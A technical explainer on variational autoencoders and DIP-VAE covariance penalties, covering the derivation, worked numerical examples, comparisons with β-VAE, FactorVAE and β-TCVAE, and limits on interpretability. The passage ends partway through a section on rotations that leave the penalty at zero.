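# Covariance penalties in variational autoencoders and whether they make latent features interpretable

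## Variational autoencoders, latent codes and what disentanglement means

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks trained together on unlabelled data. The encoder turns each input into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from that code. Each position in the list is a latent dimension. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced the method in 2013, and researchers have since used it both to generate new data and to get compact descriptions of existing data. For the second use, it matters whether each number stands for something a person can understand. The basic training objective doesn't require this. Some variants add a term to the objective in the hope of achieving it, including a family that penalises covariance between latent dimensions over the whole dataset.

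Small artificial images make the problem easier to handle. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) built *dSprites*, which some papers call 2D Shapes, for this kind of test. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows one white square, ellipse or heart on a black background. Five properties determine all 4,096 pixels: the shape, its size (6 values), its rotation (40), and its horizontal and vertical position (32 each). Every combination occurs exactly once, which gives 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. A factor of variation is a property, such as size or position, that varies in the data and that one would like a latent dimension to capture.

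Ideally, the code would then be five numbers, one per factor. Position and size fit this ideal, but shape and rotation fit it less neatly. Shape is a category with no natural order. Rotation is circular, so a heart at 359 degrees looks almost exactly like a heart at 0, although the two are at opposite ends of the range.

### From image to code and back

A VAE models each image as the result of two steps. First, a code $z$ is drawn from a fixed distribution called the prior, which is almost always the standard Gaussian $N(0, I)$, so every latent dimension has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the others. Then the decoder converts $z$ into an image. For black-and-white images, it outputs the probability that each of the 4,096 pixels is white.

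Ideally, training would make the real images as probable as possible under this account. But the probability of one image is an integral over every code that might have produced it, and that integral has no workable formula. The encoder gets round this by supplying an educated guess at which codes could have produced the image $x$. The guess is a Gaussian. For each latent dimension $j$ the encoder outputs a centre $\mu_j(x)$, the encoder mean, and a spread $\sigma_j^2(x)$, the encoder variance. The Gaussian is diagonal, which means that for any single image the uncertainty in one dimension has nothing to do with the uncertainty in another. The decoder then receives a random draw from this Gaussian,

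$$z_j = \mu_j(x) + \sigma_j(x)\,\epsilon_j, \qquad \epsilon_j \sim N(0,1).$$

Writing the sample this way keeps the randomness in $\epsilon$, outside the networks, so gradient descent can still adjust the mean and the variance.

Training maximises, on average over the images,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's Gaussian for the image, $p(z)$ is the prior and $p(x|z)$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the image. The left-hand part is the reconstruction term. For a dSprites image it adds up, pixel by pixel, the log of the probability that the decoder gave to the pixel's true colour. The right-hand part is the KL term. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another, and it is zero only when the two are the same.

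Kingma and Welling explain in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) that the whole expression is a lower bound on the log-probability of the image, so it is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The bound falls short by exactly the KL divergence between the encoder's guess and the true distribution of codes for that image. Raising the bound therefore improves both the model of the images and the encoder's guess.

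With Gaussians on both sides the KL term has a closed form:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1\right).$$

A latent dimension with mean 0 and variance 1 adds nothing to the KL term. A dimension that encodes an image precisely, with mean 1 and variance 0.01, adds about 2.3 nats (units of information measured with natural logarithms). The reconstruction and KL terms therefore conflict. To reconstruct a heart in the correct one of 32 columns, the decoder needs codes that differ clearly between columns, but making the codes this distinct increases the KL term. An ordinary autoencoder has no KL term and relies on a narrow middle layer to force compression. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) describes it as the special case of a VAE in which the noise has shrunk to zero and the prior term is gone.

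### Dimensions that switch off

The number of latent dimensions in a VAE has to be chosen before training, and it is usually larger than the data need. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, used ten for every dataset, including dSprites, which has only five factors. A dimension with mean 0 and variance 1 adds nothing to the KL penalty, so training tends to move the spare dimensions to those values. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, call a dimension passive when its encoder mean stays near 0, its encoder variance stays near 1, and changing it does not affect the decoder's output. An active dimension has an encoder variance far below 1.

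That definition concerns one image at a time. Bonheme and Grzes (2021), in *Be More Active!*, extended it to a whole dataset, which adds mixed dimensions, active for some images and passive for others. Most people use a cruder rule and count a dimension as active if the variance of its encoder mean across the dataset exceeds 0.01. Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, point out that such rules measure only how much a dimension varies. A dimension that varies very little can still contain some information about the factors, which can be recovered by correcting for the difference in scale. "Passive" is therefore best read as describing how much a dimension varies and whether the decoder uses it.

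### One image, and all of them

So far each image has its own small Gaussian cloud of possible codes. Pile up the clouds of all 737,280 images and the result is the aggregate posterior,

$$q(z) = \int q(z|x)\,p(x)\,dx,$$

the distribution of latent codes over the whole dataset, encoder noise included. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, the paper that proposed the covariance penalty, call it the "inferred prior".

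A diagonal encoder gives each image a Gaussian distribution with uncorrelated latent dimensions, but those dimensions can still be correlated across the whole dataset. Suppose one image's distribution is centred at (−1, −1) and another's at (1, 1). Together they lie along a diagonal, so the two dimensions covary. The KL term pushes each image's distribution towards the standard Gaussian. If it succeeded completely, the combined distribution would also be a standard Gaussian, but every image would have the same distribution and the code would carry no information. In a useful code, the distributions differ between images, so the latent dimensions can covary.

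The "code" of an image can refer to either of two representations. During training, the decoder receives a random draw, the sampled representation. Afterwards, people usually drop the noise and use the encoder mean, the mean representation. Passive dimensions make the two behave quite differently. Suppose an active dimension A has encoder means with variance 1 across the dataset, and a passive dimension B has an encoder mean that is always one hundredth of A's. In the mean representation, A and B have a correlation of exactly 1. In the sampled representation, B consists almost entirely of noise with variance 1, and the correlation falls to about 0.01. The covariance is 0.01 in both, because the noise in A is unrelated to the noise in B. Whether two dimensions look entangled can therefore depend on which representation one examines and on whether one measures correlation or covariance.

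People use latent traversals to see what a dimension does. They encode an image of a heart, for example, then vary one dimension of its code from −3 to 3 in steps of 1, keeping the others fixed, and decode each version. If the heart moves from left to right and nothing else changes, the dimension appears to encode horizontal position. If the pictures are all the same, the dimension is probably passive. However, a traversal only shows how the decoder behaves around one starting image, and someone has to judge the pictures by eye.

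### The hope behind the field

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, argued that a picture results from many interacting sources, such as lights, object shapes and materials, and that a good representation would separate them. They wanted to learn the separation from large amounts of unlabelled data, and noted that different factors tend to change independently of one another, a statistical pattern that a learning method can use. They did not settle how to turn this goal into a training criterion. Kumar and colleagues proposed one, and listed interpretability among the benefits: "a human expert may be able to assign meanings to the dimensions". The "may" is important, because meeting a statistical criterion does not ensure that people can interpret the dimensions.

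### Decorrelated, independent, disentangled, interpretable

Papers often conflate four properties when moving from covariance penalties to interpretability. Latent dimensions are decorrelated when every pair has zero covariance across the dataset, meaning that no two are linearly related. They are independent when they have no statistical relation of any kind, so knowing some of them tells you nothing about the others. A code is disentangled when each latent dimension responds to one factor of variation. A dimension is interpretable when a person can say what it does and use that knowledge correctly.

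Decorrelation is easy to achieve. Principal components analysis, a linear method far older than VAEs, already does it. But decorrelated features can still be strongly dependent. Suppose a code consists of $h$ and $h^2$, where $h$ is a shape's horizontal position, running from −1 at the left of the image to 1 at the right. If positions are distributed symmetrically about the centre, shapes on the left and right contribute equal and opposite amounts to the covariance, so it is exactly zero, even though $h$ completely determines $h^2$.

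Independence still leaves the axes free. Imagine a version of dSprites in which horizontal position $h$ and size $s$ vary continuously and independently, each on a scale that makes it a standard Gaussian. Use the code

$$z_1 = \frac{h+s}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{h-s}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

These two numbers are also independent standard Gaussians, so they match the prior perfectly, and the decoder can recover $h$ and $s$ from them without loss. But moving the heart to the right changes both numbers, and a traversal of $z_1$ shows a heart that grows as it moves, so the code is not disentangled even though its components are independent. Rolínek and colleagues make the same argument with faces. Rotating a code made of head angle, skin brightness and hair length makes each new number a blend of the three, while reconstruction stays as good as before. Locatello and colleagues prove a general version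 that doesn't require Gaussians.

If the code in this example mixed horizontal position with vertical position instead of with size, the two new axes would be the diagonals of the image, which are easy to name. The code would count as entangled only because the dataset's makers chose to list horizontal and vertical position as the factors, so "disentangled" always means disentangled with respect to some list of factors.

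A code can be disentangled but not interpretable. Suppose one latent dimension depends only on horizontal position, but its values are assigned to the 32 columns in scrambled order, so that column 1 gets 0.7, column 2 gets −1.3 and column 3 gets 0.2. If the other factors each have their own dimension, this code satisfies the definition of disentanglement. But a person who moves the slider for this dimension sees the heart jump around and can't predict where it will land next. Knowing that the dimension encodes position is little help in placing the heart.

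The four properties also can't be ordered by strength so that each implies the ones below it. Independence guarantees decorrelation, but disentanglement guarantees neither. Kumar and colleagues mention that in photographs of faces a woman is unlikely to have a beard. A code with one dimension for sex and another for beards would be disentangled, but its dimensions would be correlated because sex and beards are correlated in the photographs.

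Researchers do not agree on one definition of disentanglement, as Locatello and colleagues note. They describe the common intuition as the idea that changing one factor should change a single latent dimension. This is stricter than requiring each dimension to respond to only one factor. If two dimensions both track horizontal position and nothing else, each responds to a single factor, but changing that factor changes both dimensions. Disentanglement metrics differ partly in whether they penalize this.

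### The images that researchers test on

Four datasets come up again and again. In the first three, the makers know the true value of every factor for every image.

- dSprites has 737,280 black-and-white images of a square, ellipse or heart that varies in size, rotation and position.
- Shapes3D, which Burgess and Kim (2018), in *3D Shapes Dataset*, released, has 480,000 computer-drawn colour images of a solid object in a room, with six factors: floor colour, wall colour, object colour, size, shape and viewing orientation.
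- MPI3D, which Gondal and colleagues describe in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019), has 1,036,800 photographs of objects on a robot arm, and two simulated copies of the same size. Its seven factors are the object's colour, shape and size, the camera height, the background colour and the arm's two joint angles.
- CelebA, from MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, with 40 yes-or-no labels for each, such as whether the person wears a hat. Nobody has a complete list of the factors that make one face photograph differ from another.

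## How the covariance penalty works

The KL term is computed separately for each image, but correlations between latent dimensions appear only in the aggregate posterior, so it isn't obvious how much the ordinary KL term already penalizes them. A few lines of algebra answer this and show what Kumar and colleagues added.

### What the KL term already contains

Multiply and divide by the aggregate posterior $q(z)$ inside the averaged KL term, and it splits in two:

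$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{q(z|x)}{q(z)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\right] = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

*Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) proves line by line that the VAE's KL term, averaged over the data, is the sum of two parts. The first, $I(x;z)$, is the mutual information between image and code, which measures how much information a code carries, on average, about which image produced it. It can't exceed the logarithm of the number of images, which is about 13.5 nats for dSprites. The second is the KL divergence of the aggregate posterior from the prior.

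The prior treats the latent dimensions as independent, so that distance splits again in the same way, this time with the product of the separate distributions $q(z_j)$ in the middle:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

The divergence between $q(z)$ and the product of its marginals is the total correlation, which is zero only if the dimensions are independent. The sum adds up how far each dimension's distribution over the whole dataset is from a standard Gaussian. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) published the full three-part split and named the sum the dimension-wise KL.

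The KL term in an ordinary VAE's loss already penalizes each nat of total correlation by one nat. It penalizes the mutual information between the image and the latents at the same rate, but the decoder needs that information to reconstruct the image.

### Why add a second distance to the prior

Kumar and colleagues start from the observation that a perfectly trained VAE wouldn't need their penalty. Write $p_\theta(z|x)$ for the true distribution of codes given an image under the current decoder, and $p_\theta(z)$ for its average over the dataset. KL divergence is convex, so the distance between two averages is at most the average of the distances:

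$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p_\theta(z)\big) \le \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z|x)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the gap between the log-probability of the images and the ELBO. If training closed that gap, the aggregate posterior would equal $p_\theta(z)$. If the decoder also reproduced the distribution of real images exactly, $p_\theta(z)$ would equal the prior, and the latent dimensions would be independent.

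Usually neither happens. The model's distribution of images can be far from the real one, and gradient descent on a non-convex objective can stop well short of the best solution. Hence the explicit extra term:

$$\text{ELBO} - \lambda\, D\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $D$ is some distance between distributions and $\lambda$ sets its weight. They called the method DIP-VAE, for "disentangled inferred prior". In their account the new term creates no extra conflict with reconstruction, unlike a heavier KL term. That is right in the ideal case, where $D$ is zero anyway. Real training runs are not the ideal case, and in their own experiments the heaviest weights did make reconstructions worse.

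KL divergence would be the natural choice for $D$, but it takes too much computation here. The aggregate posterior of dSprites is a mixture of 737,280 Gaussians, so its density at a single code is a sum of 737,280 terms. Computing the KL divergence means averaging the logarithm of that sum over many codes at every training step. A third network could estimate the divergence, but this would turn training into a min-max problem of the kind that makes generative adversarial networks unstable, and the result would still be an approximation. Kumar and colleagues used a much cruder method that only tries to match the covariance matrices of the two distributions.

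### From the aggregate posterior to the encoder means

The prior's covariance matrix is the identity, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The covariance matrix of the aggregate posterior is a little harder to work out.

Take two different dimensions $i$ and $j$. For a fixed image, the encoder adds independent noise to each, so the average of $z_i z_j$ for that image is just $\mu_i(x)\mu_j(x)$. Averaging over images and subtracting the product of the overall means leaves the covariance of the encoder means, and the noise has dropped out. For a single dimension the noise stays, because the average of $z_i^2$ for one image is $\mu_i(x)^2 + \sigma_i^2(x)$. Together these give the law of total covariance for a diagonal Gaussian encoder:

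$$\mathrm{Cov}_{q(z)}[z] = \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\big[\mathrm{diag}\,\sigma^2(x)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}_{p(x)}[\mu(x)].$$

All the off-diagonal covariance comes from the encoder means. The encoder variances only add to the diagonal.

That leaves two matrices one could push towards the identity, and Kumar and colleagues tried both. DIP-VAE-I uses the covariance of the encoder means:

$$\text{ELBO} - \lambda_{od}\sum_{i\ne j}\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{p(x)}[\mu(x)]\big]_{ij}^2 - \lambda_d\sum_i\Big(\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{p(x)}[\mu(x)]\big]_{ii}-1\Big)^2.$$

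DIP-VAE-II uses the covariance of the aggregate posterior:

$$\text{ELBO} - \lambda_{od}\sum_{i\ne j}\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{q(z)}[z]\big]_{ij}^2 - \lambda_d\sum_i\Big(\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{q(z)}[z]\big]_{ii}-1\Big)^2.$$

The weight $\lambda_{od}$ applies to the off-diagonal entries and $\lambda_d$ to the diagonal ones. The sum over $i \ne j$ counts every pair twice. The two matrices have the same off-diagonal entries, so the versions differ only on the diagonal, but that difference matters a good deal.

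As Kim and Mnih point out, neither version constrains the mean of the aggregate posterior, which is left to the ordinary KL term. A penalty of zero also doesn't fix the axes, because rotating the code leaves the penalty at zero. The diagonal encoder favours axes along the decoder's local principal directions, but *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (2026) points out that this alignment need not have anything to do with meaning.

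### Two dimensions, worked through

Suppose a code has two latent dimensions, and across the dataset the encoder means have covariance

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

while the average encoder variances are 0.2 and 0.4. Adding the noise to the diagonal gives the covariance of the aggregate posterior:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.0 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 1.0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal sum is $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$ for both versions. The diagonal sum for version I is $(0.8-1)^2 + (0.6-1)^2 = 0.20$. For version II it is zero, because the noise already brings each total variance to 1. The correlation is $0.4/\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 0.58$ between the encoder means and 0.40 between the sampled codes.

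Suppose the encoder now halves both of its means and adds enough noise to keep the total variances at 1. Halving the means divides their variances and covariance by four.

| | Original code | Means halved, noise increased |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of the means | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average encoder variances | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.80, 0.85 |
| Off-diagonal sum, both versions | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Diagonal sum, version I | 0.20 | 1.36 |
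| Diagonal sum, version II | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation between means | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Correlation between sampled codes | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The off-diagonal sum falls by a factor of 16, but the two means are as correlated as before. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so an encoder can reduce it by shrinking its means without changing the correlation. This is why Kumar and colleagues did not penalise the off-diagonal entries alone.

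Version I prevents this shrinkage, since its diagonal term pulls the variance of each encoder mean back towards 1. Version II's diagonal term does not penalize the shrinkage as long as the noise makes up the difference. The reconstruction term still discourages it, because shrinking a mean reduces the information it carries about the image. If the means are Gaussian, the first dimension of the original code carries about 0.80 nats about the image, and after the change it carries about 0.11. A dimension that matters for reconstruction will therefore keep its variance, but one that contributes little can keep a highly correlated mean with little increase in the loss. Locatello and colleagues found that version II left the means correlated on dSprites and MPI3D, whereas version I kept them close to uncorrelated throughout.

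### How one factor ends up in several dimensions

The diagonal term of version I also has the drawback of penalising passive dimensions. The encoder mean of a passive dimension barely varies, so its diagonal entry is close to 0 and its penalty is about $\lambda_d(0-1)^2 = \lambda_d$. On dSprites, Kumar and colleagues report results with $\lambda_{od} = 10$ and $\lambda_d = 100$. With these weights, a ten-dimensional code that used five dimensions for the five factors and left five passive would have a diagonal penalty of about 500. Giving one passive dimension a mean with variance 1 would remove its penalty of 100 and add as little as half a nat to the KL term. Version I therefore strongly favours keeping all ten dimensions active, whatever they encode.

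But what can the spare ones contain, if they must also be uncorrelated with the rest? Horizontal position $h$ and its square, the uncorrelated pair from the earlier example, will do. With $h$ spread evenly from −1 to 1, rescaling each to mean 0 and variance 1 gives

$$z_1 = \sqrt{3}\,h, \qquad z_2 = \sqrt{45/4}\,\big(h^2 - \tfrac13\big).$$

If these are the encoder means, version I's penalty is zero, even though one factor now occupies two dimensions. Kumar and colleagues call this splitting, and because of it they recommend version II when the data have fewer factors than the code has dimensions. Version II's penalty is zero for a passive dimension, because an encoder variance of 1 is enough to bring its diagonal entry to the target of 1. The researchers expected version I to do well on photographs of faces, which have many factors and no complete list of them.

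Version II can fail in the opposite way. If every dimension becomes passive, the penalty and the information in the code both vanish, and again only the reconstruction term prevents this.

### The optional third-moment term

Covariance is a second moment, an average of products of two deviations. Kumar and colleagues also describe a term for third central moments,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z_i-\bar z_i)(z_j-\bar z_j)(z_k-\bar z_k)\big],$$

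which are all zero for the Gaussian prior. The penalty is the squared size of these moments for the aggregate posterior. For the split position code above, the average of $z_1^2 z_2$ is about 0.89, so this term would detect a dependence that the covariance misses completely.

The penalty doesn't detect every dependence between latent features. Suppose a code represents a rotation angle $\theta$ by the pair $\sqrt2\cos\theta$ and $\sqrt2\sin\theta$, with all angles equally common. The variances are 1, and the covariance and all the third moments are 0, but the two numbers are still tightly dependent because their squares always add up to 2. This is a sensible code for an encoder to learn, since rotation is circular.

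Kumar and colleagues used the third-moment term for version II on dSprites, with a weight of 200, but switched it off for CelebA. Locatello and colleagues left it out of their reimplementation because the original paper gives no implementation details. The two groups' "DIP-VAE-II" results therefore come from slightly different objectives.

### One training step

Because the penalty only needs a covariance matrix, adding it to an existing VAE takes a few lines of code. With a minibatch of $M$ images, one step goes like this:

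1. Run the encoder on every image to get its encoder means $\mu_j(x_n)$ and encoder variances $\sigma_j^2(x_n)$.
2. Draw one code per image, decode it, and compute the reconstruction and KL terms as in any VAE.
3. Subtract the batch average $\bar\mu_j$ from each mean, and form the matrix $C_{ij} = \frac1M\sum_n(\mu_i(x_n)-\bar\mu_i)(\mu_j(x_n)-\bar\mu_j)$. For version II, add the batch average of $\sigma_i^2$ to each diagonal entry.
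4. Compute the two sums of squares, multiply them by $\lambda_{od}$ and $\lambda_d$, and subtract them from the ELBO.
5. Backpropagate through everything and update both networks.

The gradient shows what the penalty does to an individual image. The off-diagonal part changes with one encoder mean at the rate

$$\frac{4\lambda_{od}}{M}\sum_{j\ne i} C_{ij}\,\big(\mu_j(x_n)-\bar\mu_j\big).$$

Training moves $\mu_i(x_n)$ in the opposite direction. In the worked example the covariance is 0.4, so if an image's second mean is above average, the penalty pushes its first mean down. The diagonal part pushes a dimension's means away from their average when the variance is below 1, and towards it when the variance is above 1. The penalty affects the decoder only indirectly, through the codes it receives from the encoder.

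Estimating the covariance from a minibatch introduces noise. For two unrelated dimensions with variance 1, the estimate from $M$ images has a standard deviation of roughly $1/\sqrt M$, so its square averages about $1/M$ even though the true covariance is zero. With ten active dimensions of this kind, the covariance matrix has 90 off-diagonal entries. Their squares sum to about 0.23 on average for a batch of 400, the size Kumar and colleagues used on dSprites, and about 1.4 for a batch of 64, the size Locatello and colleagues used on every dataset. Part of the penalty at the smaller size therefore comes from chance, and the encoder can reduce that part only by shrinking its means. Kumar and colleagues tried a running estimate of the covariance, updated with every minibatch, but saw no significant improvement.

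### The weights people have used

Published weights vary widely. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) uses version II as a baseline, with a separate pair of weights for each of seven datasets. *DIPVAE FMNIST*, a tutorial notebook for IBM's explainability toolkit, sets an off-diagonal weight of only 0.001.

| Source | Version | $\lambda_{od}$ | $\lambda_d$ |
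|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, dSprites | I | 1 to 500 | 10 × $\lambda_{od}$ |
| Kumar and colleagues, CelebA | I | 1 to 500 | 50 × $\lambda_{od}$ |
| Kumar and colleagues, dSprites | II | 5 and 500 in the main results | equal to $\lambda_{od}$ |
| Kumar and colleagues, CelebA | II | 1 and 80 in the main results | half of $\lambda_{od}$ |
| Locatello and colleagues | I | 1 to 50 | 10 × $\lambda_{od}$ |
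| Locatello and colleagues | II | 1 to 50 | equal to $\lambda_{od}$ |
| *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* | II | 0.01 to 5 | 0.5 to 10 |
| *DIPVAE FMNIST* | II | 0.001 | "factor" of 10 |

The effect of a given penalty weight depends on the exact formula and the rest of the implementation. If the code averages the reconstruction error over an image's 4,096 pixels instead of summing it, the same $\lambda_{od}$ has 4,096 times as much influence relative to that error. The 2026 framework's printed diagonal term is $(v^2-1)^2$ instead of $(v-1)^2$, where $v$ is the variance. Both are zero at $v = 1$, but the printed form is about four times as steep near there. In 2018, Kim and Mnih wanted to compare their method with DIP-VAE but gave up because they could find neither public code nor enough experimental detail.

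### Three objectives that reweight the KL term

β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues proposed in 2017, is the simplest of the alternatives. It multiplies the whole KL term by a number β greater than 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

β-VAE pulls the code distribution of each image towards the prior. A dimension that adds 2.3 nats to the loss in a plain VAE adds 9.2 nats at β = 4, regardless of the rest of the dataset. The covariance penalty depends only on the pooled matrix. If half the images have mean 1 in that dimension and the other half have mean −1, the variance of the means is 1 and version I adds no penalty for it. Kumar and colleagues regard this as the main advantage of their approach, because both methods move the covariance of the aggregate posterior towards the identity, but β-VAE does so by making each image's code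 less sensitive to the image.

In terms of the three-part split, β-VAE raises the price of mutual information, total correlation and dimension-wise KL together. Kim and Mnih argued that charging extra for mutual information may be neither necessary nor desirable. Their FactorVAE adds a charge for total correlation alone:

$$\text{ELBO} - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big).$$

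Total correlation depends on the same mixture of 737,280 Gaussians, so "Disentangling by Factorising" estimates it with a discriminator, a separate network trained to distinguish ordinary sampled codes from shuffled ones. Shuffling each dimension separately across a batch of images removes any dependence between dimensions but preserves each one's distribution. If $D(z)$ is the discriminator's probability that a code is unshuffled, the average of $\log\frac{D(z)}{1-D(z)}$ over ordinary codes approximates the total correlation. The discriminator, which had six layers of 1,000 units, consistently underestimated the total correlation, but the true value did fall during training.

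Chen and colleagues arrived at the same penalty with their β-TCVAE. They put separate weights on the three parts, found that only the weight on total correlation made much difference, and kept the other two at 1:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x|z)] - I(x;z) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) - \sum_j\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

With $\beta = 1 + \gamma$, the β-TCVAE objective is the same as the FactorVAE objective, but the two methods estimate total correlation differently. β-TCVAE approximates $q(z)$ from the minibatch, with a weighting that accounts for the batch always including the image that produced the code. This estimate is biased, but it doesn't need a discriminator. The weighting matters because a plain average can fail badly. When Kim and Mnih tried one, even a batch of 10,000 images gave negative values for total correlation, which is impossible for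 a KL divergence. This happened because the encoder's Gaussians become so narrow during training that a code usually falls far out in the tails of every Gaussian in the batch.

### Covariance as an approximation to total correlation

Estimating total correlation takes all this machinery because the aggregate posterior can have any shape. If it happened to be Gaussian, a formula would do. Let $R$ be its correlation matrix. Then

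$$\mathrm{TC} = -\tfrac12\log\det R.$$

Write $R = I + E$, where $E$ holds the correlations $r_{ij}$ and has zeros on its diagonal. For small $E$, $\log\det(I+E) \approx \mathrm{tr}(E) - \tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(E^2)$. The trace of $E$ is zero and the trace of $E^2$ is the sum of all the squared correlations, so

$$\mathrm{TC} \approx \tfrac14\sum_{i\ne j} r_{ij}^2 = \tfrac12\sum_{i<j} r_{ij}^2.$$

Total correlation is about half the sum of the squared pairwise correlations, counting each pair once. When the variances are 1, covariances equal correlations, so the off-diagonal sum in DIP-VAE-II, which counts each pair twice, is about four times the total correlation. In the worked example, the sampled codes have correlation 0.4 and the off-diagonal sum is 0.32. The approximation gives a total correlation of 0.080 nats, and the exact Gaussian value is $-\tfrac12\log(1-0.16) \approx 0.087$ nats.

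The same expansion applies to the diagonal. For a dimension with mean 0 and variance $v$, the dimension-wise KL is $\tfrac12(v-1-\log v)$, or about $\tfrac14(v-1)^2$ near $v=1$. So for nearly Gaussian codes with covariance close to the identity, version II increases the penalty on total correlation and dimension-wise KL and leaves the penalty on mutual information unchanged.

| Objective | Mutual information | Total correlation | Dimension-wise KL |
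|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| β-VAE | $\beta$ | $\beta$ | $\beta$ |
| FactorVAE | 1 | $1+\gamma$ | 1 |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | $\beta$ | 1 |
| DIP-VAE-II (approximately) | 1 | $1+4\lambda_{od}$ | $1+4\lambda_d$ |

Version I doesn't fit in this table, because it acts on the encoder means and ignores the noise.

The table also gives a rough conversion between the penalty weights. A weight of $\lambda_{od} = 10$ is about as strong as $\gamma = 40$, which is close to the settings that worked best for FactorVAE on dSprites. Locatello and colleagues searched $\gamma$ from 10 to 100 for FactorVAE, β from 1 to 10 for β-TCVAE (0 to 9 in units of $\gamma$), and $\lambda_{od}$ from 1 to 50 for DIP-VAE-II (4 to 200 in units of $\gamma$). So when two of these methods behave differently, the strength of the penalty may be as much the reason as its form.

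The approximation penalizes strong correlations too weakly. At a correlation of 0.9, the Gaussian total correlation is 0.83 nats, but the quadratic form gives 0.41. As the correlation approaches 1, the true value grows without limit, while the squared covariance never exceeds 1. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) describes the same behaviour in the log-determinant itself, whose diagonal part guards against dimensions with no variance and whose off-diagonal part acts as a decorrelation penalty.

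The more serious failure comes from codes that aren't Gaussian. The split position code has zero covariance but a very large total correlation. Locatello and colleagues measured total correlation by fitting a Gaussian to 10,000 codes. They compare this procedure to the DIP-VAE-I penalty and say that only a high value is informative.

### An older penalty and a Bayesian version

Squared covariance was in use as a training penalty before DIP-VAE. Cheung, Bansal and colleagues (2014), in *Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks*, trained ordinary autoencoders whose code had two blocks: units $\hat y$ that predict a known label, such as a facial expression, and latent units $z$ for everything else. They penalised the covariance between the blocks,

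$$\frac12\sum_{ij}\Big[\frac1N\sum_n(\hat y_i^n-\bar y_i)(z_j^n-\bar z_j)\Big]^2,$$

and found no problems with minibatches as small as 50. With 793 latent units and no penalty, information about expression leaked into the latent units, and changing the label no longer changed the decoded face. The penalty fixed that. It does nothing to separate the latent units from one another, and it needs labels, so it solves an easier problem than the one Kumar and colleagues set themselves. It remains in use: *scCBGM* (2026) applies a squared cross-covariance between known concepts and unknown factors in a model of single-cell data. *Disentangled Deep Priors for Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) is nearer to DIP-VAE-I, with correlation penalties that it estimates from the encoder means of each minibatch.

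Ansari and Soh (2019), in *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations*, objected to adding a penalty to the ELBO and changed the prior instead. In their model the covariance matrix of the codes is itself random, with an inverse-Wishart distribution (a standard distribution over covariance matrices) centred on the identity. This prior gives the ELBO a closed-form term that keeps the covariance near the identity. A single parameter, the degrees of freedom $\nu$, replaces $\lambda_{od}$ and $\lambda_d$. It acts like a count of imaginary observations in favour of independence, so a large $\nu$ holds the covariance close to the identity and a small one lets the dimensions correlate if that fits the data better. The encoder outputs a full covariance matrix for each image, so off-diagonal covariance can come from the noise as well as from the means.

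## What theory proves about decorrelated latents

### A rotation that costs nothing

Take two independent factors, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each spread evenly between $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$, which gives each a variance of 1. Suppose the encoder means are

$$z_1=\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Both codes have variance 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of the two factors, which is zero. The covariance matrix is therefore the identity, and the penalty is zero (for version II, this assumes negligible encoder noise). But a linear fit from either code to either factor explains exactly half of the factor's variance ($R^2 = 0.5$), which is the most evenly two uncorrelated codes can mix two factors.

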